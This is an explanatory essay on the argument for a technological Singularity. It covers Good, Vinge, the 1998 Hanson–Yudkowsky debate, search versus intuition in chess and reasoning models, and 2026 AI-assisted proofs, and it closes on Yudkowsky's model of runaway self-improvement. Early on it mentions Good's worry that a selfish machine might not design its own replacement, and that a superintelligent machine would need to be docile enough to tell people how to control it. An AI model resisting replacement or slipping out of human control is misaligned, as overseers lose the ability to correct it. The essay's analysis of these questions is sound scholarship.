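# The argument for a Singularity from self-improving intelligence, and who is able to assess it

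## What was the Singularity argument of the 1990s?

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in history, the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human. People who expect it usually reason that smarter minds would be better at making smarter minds, so progress would no longer depend on human brains and each advance would help produce the next. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge made it famous under its present name, and in September 1998 a group of scientists, philosophers, novelists and programmers debated it by email for two weeks. One of them, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reduced the case to two reasons and added that people could argue about either only with someone who understood the technology. Robin Hanson, the economist and former AI researcher who had organised the debate,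 disagreed.

### From Good to Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the core of the argument. In an early sketch, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that expense would then probably buy the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would buy a baby Newton. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling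 below the level of gifted humans, though he bet against it.

The version that later writers quote came three years afterwards, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher David Chalmers starts from it as the basic argument in *The Singularity*. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
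2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, and he believed human survival depended on building one early.

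Step 3 doesn't follow from the definition in step 1 alone. Humans designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. That is reasonable if a better design is possible, and if the humans were held back by lack of skill rather than lack of money, materials or time for experiments. Step 4 requires further assumptions. Good gave no figure for how much better each machine would be than the last, or for how long each would take to build. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. Most of the later dispute is about this separate question of whether improvement speeds up or levels off.

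Vinge adopted Good's idea of runaway growth in intelligence and described more ways it could start. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay first presented at a NASA symposium, listed four: computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds, large networks might do so together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge called the routes that build on people and their networks "intelligence amplification". He thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. Vinge's Singularity therefore did not depend on a program that rewrites its own code, the route Yudkowsky later chose.

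Three of the four routes depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date on its steady progress over the previous decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out that for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been saying such things were at most thirty years away. Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and as of December 2026, Vinge's range has four years left.

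Hardware trends can predict when the Singularity will happen only if one knows how much hardware a mind needs, and in 1993 nobody knew. Vinge described how opinion was divided at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, there might never be a Singularity, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to continue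 it.

Vinge based his expectation of a fast change on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine able to run such simulations much faster than a brain would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and when he asked what the world would be like afterwards, he meant a month or two later, or even a day or two.

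Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the email debate, thought the real disagreement was about timescale. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that our descendants might become almost unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge expected the same transformation within a few years. Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while the brain's speed stayed the same, and hardly sped up over the next century, while computing speeds rose enormously. These are good objections to any simple proportion between processor speed and the rate of progress. They weaken the analogy itself less, because the jump from natural selection to human thought changed where trials took place, not only how fast they ran. But Vinge's analogy rests on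 a single precedent, and the step he predicted, from trials in a slow head to trials in a fast one, looks more like a change of clock speed than like that precedent.

Vinge partly recognized the difficulty. His 1993 essay distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a profoundly different kind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. Faster simulation therefore produces only weak superhumanity. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity, which requires something that makes minds deeper as well as faster.

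### What people meant by the word

By 1998 the word covered several different predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity and Predictability*, separated three:

- **Verticality:** at some point the speed of technological development becomes extremely great.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

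Any of these claims could be true without the others. Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three. If the first two came true but the third did not, he asked, would there have been no Singularity, or one whose nature Vinge had got wrong? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. He doubted Unpredictability, and regretted that some writers had made it part of the definition.

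People continued to use the word in different senses. A decade later, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature. One of them, the "inflexion point", is when technological growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what Good meant. Another is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, though Sandberg found few if any people who thought that plausible. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field into three schools (accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion) and observed that their strong claims conflict, although their modest claims support one another. For instance, extending today's smooth trend in computer chips to 2099 contradicts both the event horizon school, which holds that the future beyond superhuman minds is unpredictable, and the intelligence explosion school,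 which expects such minds to break the trend by speeding it up.

Replying to commentators in 1998, Vinge reduced his view to two claims: that the creation of superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In Bostrom's terms, he kept Superintelligence as a plausible prospect and weakened Unpredictability a good deal, though he admitted to a lingering intuition in favour of its strong form. He dropped Verticality from the definition and called it a plausible side effect. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and general relativity as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

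The remaining question was pace, and the debate's two terms for it are still used. In a *hard takeoff*, intelligence goes from roughly human to far superhuman in hours to months. In a *soft takeoff*, this takes years to decades. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, added a third possibility, that no Singularity happens, or none that anyone could recognise. He ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, arising from computing spread finely across many machines. He put no Singularity second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

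Vinge gave that second outcome a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips would yield only steady progress in programs. He offered the law only as an explanation analysts might give in 2050 if nothing had happened. He thought a hard takeoff more likely but hoped for a soft one, which he wrote would be much safer. He feared a hard takeoff in the middle of an arms race, with two states each convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win outright.

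### The debate of September 1998

Hanson thought talk about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it critically, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join in on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The commentators included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Bostrom and Max More, and Sandberg, Hanson and Yudkowsky. Good was invited but sent nothing, as were Moravec and Marvin Minsky, two of the best-known AI researchers Hanson had asked, who sent nothing either.

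Hanson and Yudkowsky, whose exchange matters most here, had different backgrounds. Hanson's curriculum vitae lists five years of machine-learning research at Lockheed's Artificial Intelligence Center, from 1984 to 1989, and four of Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center. By 1998 he was a research scholar in health policy at Berkeley, and he argued mostly as an economist. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes that Yudkowsky never attended college. He had been publishing on the Singularity since at least 1996, when he announced his essay *Staring Into The Singularity*. On the second day of the open debate, he posted a half-finished design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), for the other participants to read. It was about "seed AI", his term for a program that understands and rewrites its own code,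 and that might start well below human level.

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed construction of objects molecule by molecule, using machines that can also copy themselves. It entered the debate because it would let a superhuman mind act quickly on the physical world. Yudkowsky held that enough intelligence would yield nanotechnology, which could turn the planet into a computer, and that this would meet any standard he had for explosive growth.

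### Yudkowsky's three claims

By late September, after the official two weeks had ended, Hanson was still asking why anyone should prefer simple models with explosive growth to equally simple models without it. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Professional intuitions*, a post of 25 September, replied that no simple model was any good, his own included. His confidence came from picturing the system itself, and he put it in a short passage with three parts:

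1. **Big wins.** Single changes can raise a mind's ability by a large amount. Yudkowsky believed this because he had looked "a little beyond the limits" of his own mind and seen how "deeper searches or new intuitions" could enhance intelligence. A deeper search looks more steps ahead. By a new intuition he meant something like an added sense: a "programming cortex" would do for writing code what an auditory cortex does for music.
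2. **The foresight argument.** If a present mind can see that far ahead, a future mind will see much further still. He inferred that the revolution to come is unimaginable.
3. **The expertise claim.** These are ultimately the only reasons for believing in a Singularity, and "neither can be argued except with someone who understands the technology".

The word "only" is surprising, because Yudkowsky's reasons include neither Good's chain of machines designing machines nor Vinge's faster simulation. The chain is implied, since a seed AI would be the one to get the big wins, but Yudkowsky based his case on what he could already see of those wins. In Bostrom's terms, the first claim supports Superintelligence and the second supports something close to Unpredictability. Neither directly supports Verticality, because large improvements might arrive slowly, and a mind might see far ahead without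 getting there soon. Hanson made this point in the same exchange, saying that Yudkowsky had to argue about rates of change, not eventual consequences.

The third claim is about who can judge the other two. If it is right, a reader without technical knowledge can believe or disbelieve in the Singularity but cannot usefully argue either way. The following sections test the first two claims against the objections and later evidence, and the third against what experts and outsiders have correctly predicted.

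On his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". He still held the conclusion in 2007, when he listed himself, alongside Good, as an advocate of the intelligence explosion. The 1998 passage is evidence of how the case once looked to one of its most capable defenders, but its arguments have to be judged without relying on his present authority.

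## Can deeper search or new mental faculties make a mind much smarter?

Yudkowsky's first claim gave two sources of large gains, deeper searches and new intuitions. Chess programmers have long measured how much deeper search improves play, so that half is fairly easy to test. In 1998 the other half rested on a design that existed only on paper and an analogy with the brain. The two sources overlap, because much of the benefit of a good intuition comes from ruling out options that a search would otherwise have to examine.

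### The cost of looking further ahead

A search-based chess program builds a *game tree*. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. A "move" here is one player's turn, so a move and its reply count as two. When the program has looked as far ahead as it can, it scores the positions at the tips of the tree with a rule of thumb, such as counting the pieces left on each side. It then works back from those scores to the root, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

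The *branching factor* is the number of moves available in a typical position, about 35 in chess. Each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions to score by 35, so looking one move ahead requires scoring 35 positions, two moves 1,225, and six moves about 1.8 billion.

*Pruning* reduces the number of positions the program has to examine. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that a second move would let the opponent win the program's queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because that one reply already makes the move worse than the first. The standard version, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's final choice. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If the program always happened to try the best ones first, it could search six moves deep by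 scoring about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion, and each extra move would multiply the work by only about six, the square root of 35.

Let N be the number of positions the program can afford, and b the factor by which each extra move multiplies the cost. The depth it reaches is then roughly

d = log N / log b

Making a computer a thousand times faster adds log 1000 / log b moves to its search depth. That is about 3.9 moves when b is 6 and 1.9 when b is 35. Another thousandfold speedup adds the same number again.

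That looks like a small gain, and it should caution anyone who expects intelligence to follow from processing speed. But extra speed only increases N, which adds a few moves, while better judgement about which moves to examine reduces b, which multiplies the depth. Cutting b from 35 to 6 doubles the depth for any N. To double it through speed alone, a program would have to square the number of positions it examines. A program that could tell at a glance that thirty of its thirty-five moves were hopeless would therefore gain far more than a faster chip could give it. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, however, judging moves at a glance will sometimes discard the best one.

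### What the extra depth is worth

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, co-designer of the chess machine Belle, measured the effect of deeper search by playing versions of Belle against one another that differed only in how far they looked ahead. On average, each extra move added a little over 200 rating points, enough to score about three points in every four against the shallower version. The gain shrank with depth, from more than 300 points at the shallowest levels to about 120 at the deepest level Thompson tried. Later experiments with stronger programs also suggested that the gain shrinks, though detecting the decline took very large matches.

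Even at the lowest of those rates, the four extra moves from a thousandfold speedup would add over 450 points, nearly the gap between a strong club player and a grandmaster. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, drew the same lesson from Deep Thought, the predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue, arguing that enough brute computation in a simple search tree can produce a qualitative improvement. He was right about chess, but chess is an easy case because the rules are fixed, a player has only a few dozen options at a time, and a crude count of pieces usually shows who is ahead.

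A later paper, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), measured search and trained judgement side by side. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. In the training method, AlphaZero, a network picks out promising moves, a tree search explores them to find a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then trains on what the search found. This training improves the network's judgement, which guides the next search.

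Between random and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 rating points. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Jones also varied how much the trained programs searched during play, and found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search. Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation was that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position.

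These figures show that the "logarithmic returns" of search are better than they look, at least in a contest, where only being better than the opponent counts. Two wins in three are odds of two to one, so doubling the computation roughly doubled the odds of winning. Because a rating is the logarithm of such odds, this growth appears as a straight line on a chart of rating against the logarithm of computation. But no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play, which one graphics card reached on a nine-by-nine board in under three hours.

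### Thinking time in language models

Developers gave language models a version of deeper search by training *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. The chain lets a model try an approach, detect that it fails and try another, although it isn't a game tree. Its length in *tokens* (words or pieces of words) measures how much reasoning the model has done.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a very simple way to lengthen a model's chain of reasoning. When the model is about to stop, the software suppresses the marker that ends the reasoning and inserts the word "Wait", so the model keeps exploring. After some training on worked reasoning, a model called s1-32B gave better answers the longer this method kept it reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the general rule that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm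 of the number of tokens. It adds that each kind of task has a token budget beyond which the returns fall sharply.

Companies now sell models with adjustable thinking time. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports the effect of this setting on one recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Raising the effort from 25 to 100, with no change to the model itself, lifted its average over eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about two and a half times as many tokens. That is a gain of about seven percentage points per doubling of tokens, and the higher setting removed more than a quarter of the errors.

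How much a model benefits from more thinking depends on the kind of problem. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several mental skills, put models at different thinking levels on a common scale of ability. Going from low to medium thinking raised logical reasoning by 0.31, and going from medium to high raised it by another 0.26. Spatial and intuitive problems gained the most from the first step, 0.42, but only 0.12 or 0.13 from the second. Problems about satisfying constraints gained slightly more from the second step than from the first.

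More thinking can also make a model less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two models from 2025 between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition math problems. At 500 tokens they solved 28.2% and 24.8%. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and fell with more thinking. Both models are small and now old, so the 12,000 figure is no guide to current ones. The cause is more general. A model that keeps thinking after it has found the right answer has more chances to abandon it.

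One result from November 2026 helps explain when search improves answers. The tasks in *InfoOrgBench* (2026) require a system to arrange scattered information into a sensible hierarchy. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra's effort setting changed its score by −1.0 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. This is weak evidence, because the higher setting produced only 12% more tokens. The researchers also ran the system three times on each task and combined the results. At three times the cost, a consensus of the three runs changed the score by −0.2 points and a majority vote by +0.5. When the researchers used the reference answers to pick the best of the three, the score rose by 4.5 points. The three runs therefore included better answers, but the system had no way to identify them.

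A chess program has the same weakness if it inaccurately scores the positions at the end of its search. It can look six moves ahead and still choose a move that leads to a bad position, because search only generates candidates and a separate evaluation has to identify the good ones.

### A programming cortex

Yudkowsky compared his proposed programming cortex to the auditory cortex, which turns sound into notes and rhythms before conscious thought begins. Someone without an auditory cortex could perhaps study music as a table of numbers and reason about the intervals, but slowly and badly. Yudkowsky thought human programmers were in that position with code, labouring over programs that "to an intuitive programmer are only words in a sentence".

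In May 2000, people on the Extropians list asked what a codic cortex would do. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, answered that it would perceive code, not write it. A person reading a tic-tac-toe program goes line by line, infers what the whole does from what each part should do, and soon loses track of the details. A codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of working memory. It would pick out features as the eye picks out an edge, so a missing safety check would simply be visible. He suggested that one way to build this perception was to run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones and form a picture of its behaviour from the results. Other parts of the mind would later handle concepts, goals and design.

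In Yudkowsky's view, Deep Blue had no chess cortex, because it examined boards one at a time and didn't notice patterns that recurred across its tree. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to it in 1997, had none either. He had an ordinary visual cortex and had formed very powerful concepts about what it showed him, which let him do by thought what Deep Blue did by brute search. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had imagined combining the two in a Kasparov who wonders how to get a queen to a certain square and "blinks out" for a fraction of a second while a million moves go by. With closer integration, this player would consider a dozen positions, each already the most plausible outcome of five moves of play.

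The analogy with hearing shows how much a mind loses without a faculty that suits its task. It is weaker evidence for how much a new faculty would add, since programmers already get by with tools and their faculties for language and space. The analogy also doesn't show that a new faculty would bring its gains all at once. Brown (2000), writing in the same discussion, described the codic cortex as a long list of parts: a system for modelling software components, a library of code generators, more short-term memory, and a store of exact facts about the development tools. Developers could add these one at a time, and each would help somewhat. Brown expected the end result to be a mind that wrote code several orders of magnitude faster. On this account, the improvement would look like a single large jump only to someone who compared the mind before and after all the additions.

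In his post of 25 September, Yudkowsky also wrote that the system he pictured had many opportunities for *caching*, or storing a result so as not to compute it again. He thought an intelligent compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) could use them to shrink the system to a tenth of its size, but he gave no calculation. Caching usually saves time by using more memory, so by "size" he presumably meant the computing power that the system needs. If so, and if each extra move takes six times as much computing power, the formula for depth shows that a tenfold saving adds about 1.3 moves, which is useful but doesn't create a new kind of mind. Yudkowsky himself allowed for this in *Singularity Analysis*, where he wrote that an AI stuck at some level might run ten times slower and search as widely and deeply as one with ten times the power, but that this might not be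 enough if the obstacle lay in its architecture. In a post of 17 September he placed the turning point in architectural design, and thought that this and the enhancement of human brains would each need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### A few big insights or many small ones

Hanson doubted that AI advanced by big wins. He wrote on 10 September 1998 that if most progress came from half a dozen insights, they should fit on one short page, and anyone who read and understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was very far from the case, and concluded that progress depended on a great many little insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect.

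Yudkowsky replied the same day with a list that does fit on a page. Slightly paraphrased, it runs:

- **HEARSAY II**, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s: instead of a hierarchy of procedures, use many little ones that all read and change the same shared data.
- **David Marr's theory of vision:** extract simple features from the raw image, and complex features from the simple ones.
- **Neural nets:** catch a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.
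- **Copycat**, a program that makes analogies: build an analogy from small correspondences, and let the links between high-level features decide whether it hangs together.
- **EURISKO:** rules of thumb that apply to any subject can apply to rules of thumb, and so improve themselves.

He did not think reading the list would make anyone an expert. He pointed out that general relativity fits into two sentences and takes years to understand. He called it one very complex big insight into a structure made of small, medium and large insights. This is a good answer to the one-page test, but the Singularity argument depends on a large gain from a single change, and this answer gives that up. If an insight works only for a mind that already has years of background, much of the gain comes from the background, and a program without that background can't get the gain by adopting one line.

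Yudkowsky also cited new work by the biologist H. Allen Orr, who had found that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation follow an exponential curve, with a few large ones and many small ones. Yudkowsky took this as support for big wins. But on such a curve the largest tenth of the mutations supplies only about a third of the total effect, and the largest hundredth supplies less than 6%. If progress in AI were like that, the large insights would matter a good deal, but most of the progress would still come from the smaller ones.

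Both men claimed EURISKO as support for their views. Its author, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had earlier written AM, the Automated Mathematician. According to a page on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky later founded, AM used hundreds of hand-written rules of thumb, or heuristics, to modify small pieces of code in search of interesting concepts. It did well for a while, then stopped finding them. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics, so he built EURISKO to explore and alter its own heuristics as well.

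Eurisko became famous through Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the program held a network of linked concepts, such as energy guns. It designed ships, simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleets and simulated another battle. It found, for example, that ships could easily carry enough armour to withstand energy guns. Lenat entered the resulting fleets in the national championship in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. The program also had some success in designing computer chips.

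Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a self-modifying program, beat human experts, but according to the sceptical post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, his later work based on it seems to have produced no other practical benefit. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson reports that Lenat concluded researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting many small chunks of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong, arguing that Cyc had missed all its major goals, so Lenat had succeeded with a big insight and then failed with many small ones. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky attributed EURISKO's limits to its inability to program new domains for itself. He saw this as a precedent for a seed AI, which he expected to get stuck until it understood its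 own architecture.

The evidence was too thin to support either lesson. Lenat had sorted through the program's results during the long runs that produced the first fleet, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. EURISKO's code stayed private until Lenat died in 2023, so in 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing over a program that neither could run or inspect. Cyc's troubles show that typing in facts by hand wasn't enough, but they don't show that a mind can do without facts.

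### How the abilities arrived

Nobody built a programming cortex of the kind Yudkowsky described. His 1998 design included separate "domain modules", one for each subject the AI would handle. The systems that now write software came from the third line of his list. Developers trained very large neural networks on text and code, then on tasks with answers a computer could check, and this training produced skill at programming along with skill at French and tax law. Yudkowsky was partly right about what such skill would be like. A trained network takes in a long stretch of code at once and responds to features that nobody programmed it to detect. But the same network does this for every subject, and no engineer designed the part that handles code.

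The outcome doesn't clearly settle the dispute. The idea of training many small elements counts as a big insight, and it can be stated in one sentence. But researchers had known it for decades before 1998, and for years afterwards neural networks could do very little of this. Making them capable also took more data, faster chips and many improvements in how to build and train them. Lenat was right that a capable system needs an immense number of small pieces of knowledge, but wrong about how it would get them.

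Jones's experiment with Hex is some evidence against sudden gains. Jones had wondered whether performance would show "spikes" as computation increased, which might indicate that a network had hit on some key insight, but the curves were smooth throughout. Because Jones used only one method, AlphaZero, the study can't show how much a better method would add. AlphaZero was itself such an improvement, and computers had surpassed human players on large Hex boards only in 2020. Inserting "Wait" to make a reasoning model think longer is another easy change with a large effect, though it works only on a model that has already learned to reason.

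### Intuition and search in the proofs of 2026

The best recent test of deeper search and new mental faculties together comes from mathematics. In April 2026, according to a timeline kept by the Lean project, OpenAI used a model to find a new proof about off-diagonal Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. Much larger results followed in the autumn.

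On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the equations that describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had been asking for roughly ninety years whether this could happen. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes OpenAI's account that agents running on an unreleased model reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agent started, and that putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would be about a century.

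The 88 hours are an imperfect measure of search because we can't be sure the agents started without information from earlier work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of solved problems helped prompt its effort. Buckmaster wrote that the company sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached it. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether it had trained on the pair's sessions. Knowing that a solution is within reach helps a searcher, and a hint about the route would help far more, because it reduces the number of branches to explore. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous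 problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own on 20 November.

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, which concerns how accurately one can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof, which he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

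*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note by Alpöge describing who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. For example, when the argument needed a chain of transformations called theta lifts, Claude suggested a chain whose length is the square root of X, where X is the length of the sum they were studying. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, though he added that, in hindsight, it could hardly have been anything else. In game-tree terms, Claude proposed a move that few experts would have considered.

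No hardware could have found the proof by blind search. Even if each of its 17 million lines had offered only two options, the search would have faced 2 to the power of 17 million possible texts, a number with about five million digits. A computer a thousand times faster would get only about ten lines further in the same time. The system's intuition about what to try next must therefore have kept the effective number of branches per line very close to one.

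The structure of mathematics also helped it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 modules in the proof, averaging about 97 lines each. When a mathematician splits a theorem into smaller results and proves each separately, the amounts of searching required add up instead of multiplying. Deciding where to split takes judgement, but it turns a very deep search into a long series of shallow ones. Lean also provides a reliable way to recognise success, which the system in the *InfoOrgBench* experiment lacked. A bad guess uses some computation and then fails the check, so a system can guess boldly and often.

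Both sides of the old argument about big and small insights could cite this proof as support. Alpöge conveyed what he regarded as its central surprise in a few sentences. However, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt to write out the complete argument in ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". He expects mathematicians to shorten it enormously, perhaps very soon. If they do, the proof will look more like one large insight.

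In a comment on the proof, also in Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky says that the methods should generalise to making AI very good at anything one can definitely test, and that this includes making better AI. The first claim follows fairly well from how the proof came about, if the tests are as quick and easy to run as Lean's. Lean's checkers went through all 17 million lines within a day or so. A new drug needs years of trials, and it is hard even to write down a test for something like how best to organise scattered information. AI research falls somewhere in between, because a program's speed is easy to measure but finding out whether a new training method makes a better model can require training one.

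## Would a machine that improves itself speed up or level off?

A single improvement to a mind, however large, is not enough to sustain Good's chain of machines designing machines. Each improvement has to help produce the next, by enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to meet this condition because it would be improving the same abilities it used to make improvements.

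### A system that works on itself

Early in the September 1998 debate, Yudkowsky contrasted evolution, which improved human brains (B optimising A), with a seed AI, which would improve itself (C optimising C). Hanson answered that cultures change what adults teach the young, and so are "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". Yudkowsky replied on 10 September that when evolution made our ancestors smarter, their intelligence may have sped up the growth of culture and population, but it didn't speed up evolution or make them smarter still. A culture is closer to C optimising C than a species is, though it can't alter its members' brains.

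Yudkowsky also put the contrast as an equation, y′ = P(y), which means that the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. He added that he would bet all his worldly possessions against a real AI following it. The equation allows very different kinds of growth. If P(y) is y, growth is exponential. If it is y², y becomes infinite in a finite time. If it is 1/y, progress keeps slowing down forever. So if we know only that a system works on itself, we know that its level affects its rate of progress, but not whether a higher level makes progress faster or slower.

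*Singularity Analysis* describes the loop more fully, using three quantities. *Power* is the raw computing speed available to the AI. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence its program gets out of that power. Power and efficiency together determine *intelligence*, which in turn affects efficiency, because a smarter program can better optimise its own code. In the short term the AI can't get more power, so whether its self-improvement speeds up or levels off depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence adds.

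Suppose each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain k times as large. A first gain of 1 then leads to gains of k, k², k³ and so on. If k is 0.9, all the gains, including the first, add up to 10, and the AI never gets past that. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky called the place where the gains die away a bottleneck, and the place where they begin to sustain themselves the "Transcend Point".

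Yudkowsky (2013) borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics in his later, more formal treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In physics, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In the first self-sustaining reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. So k determines whether a reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes. For an AI, a round consists of thinking of a change, making it and finding out whether it worked.

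A seed AI at the architectural bottleneck, where Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had stopped, could speed up its existing routines but not design new ones. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted "a sharp snap upwards" once it understood its own architecture, starting below human level and quickly passing it. How far the snap went would depend on spare computing power, so a worse first program would improve more explosively. A clumsily written seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain. Once it had made itself as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would fit on 1% of its hardware, leaving the rest for it to grow into. A very well written one might need only a tenth of a brain's power and have none to spare. It could then stay at human level for years while computers doubled in power two or three times, though he put the upper limit at ten years.

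He was open about how much of this was guesswork. In the list of stages he sent Hanson, he wrote "Begin guesses" just before the sudden snap.

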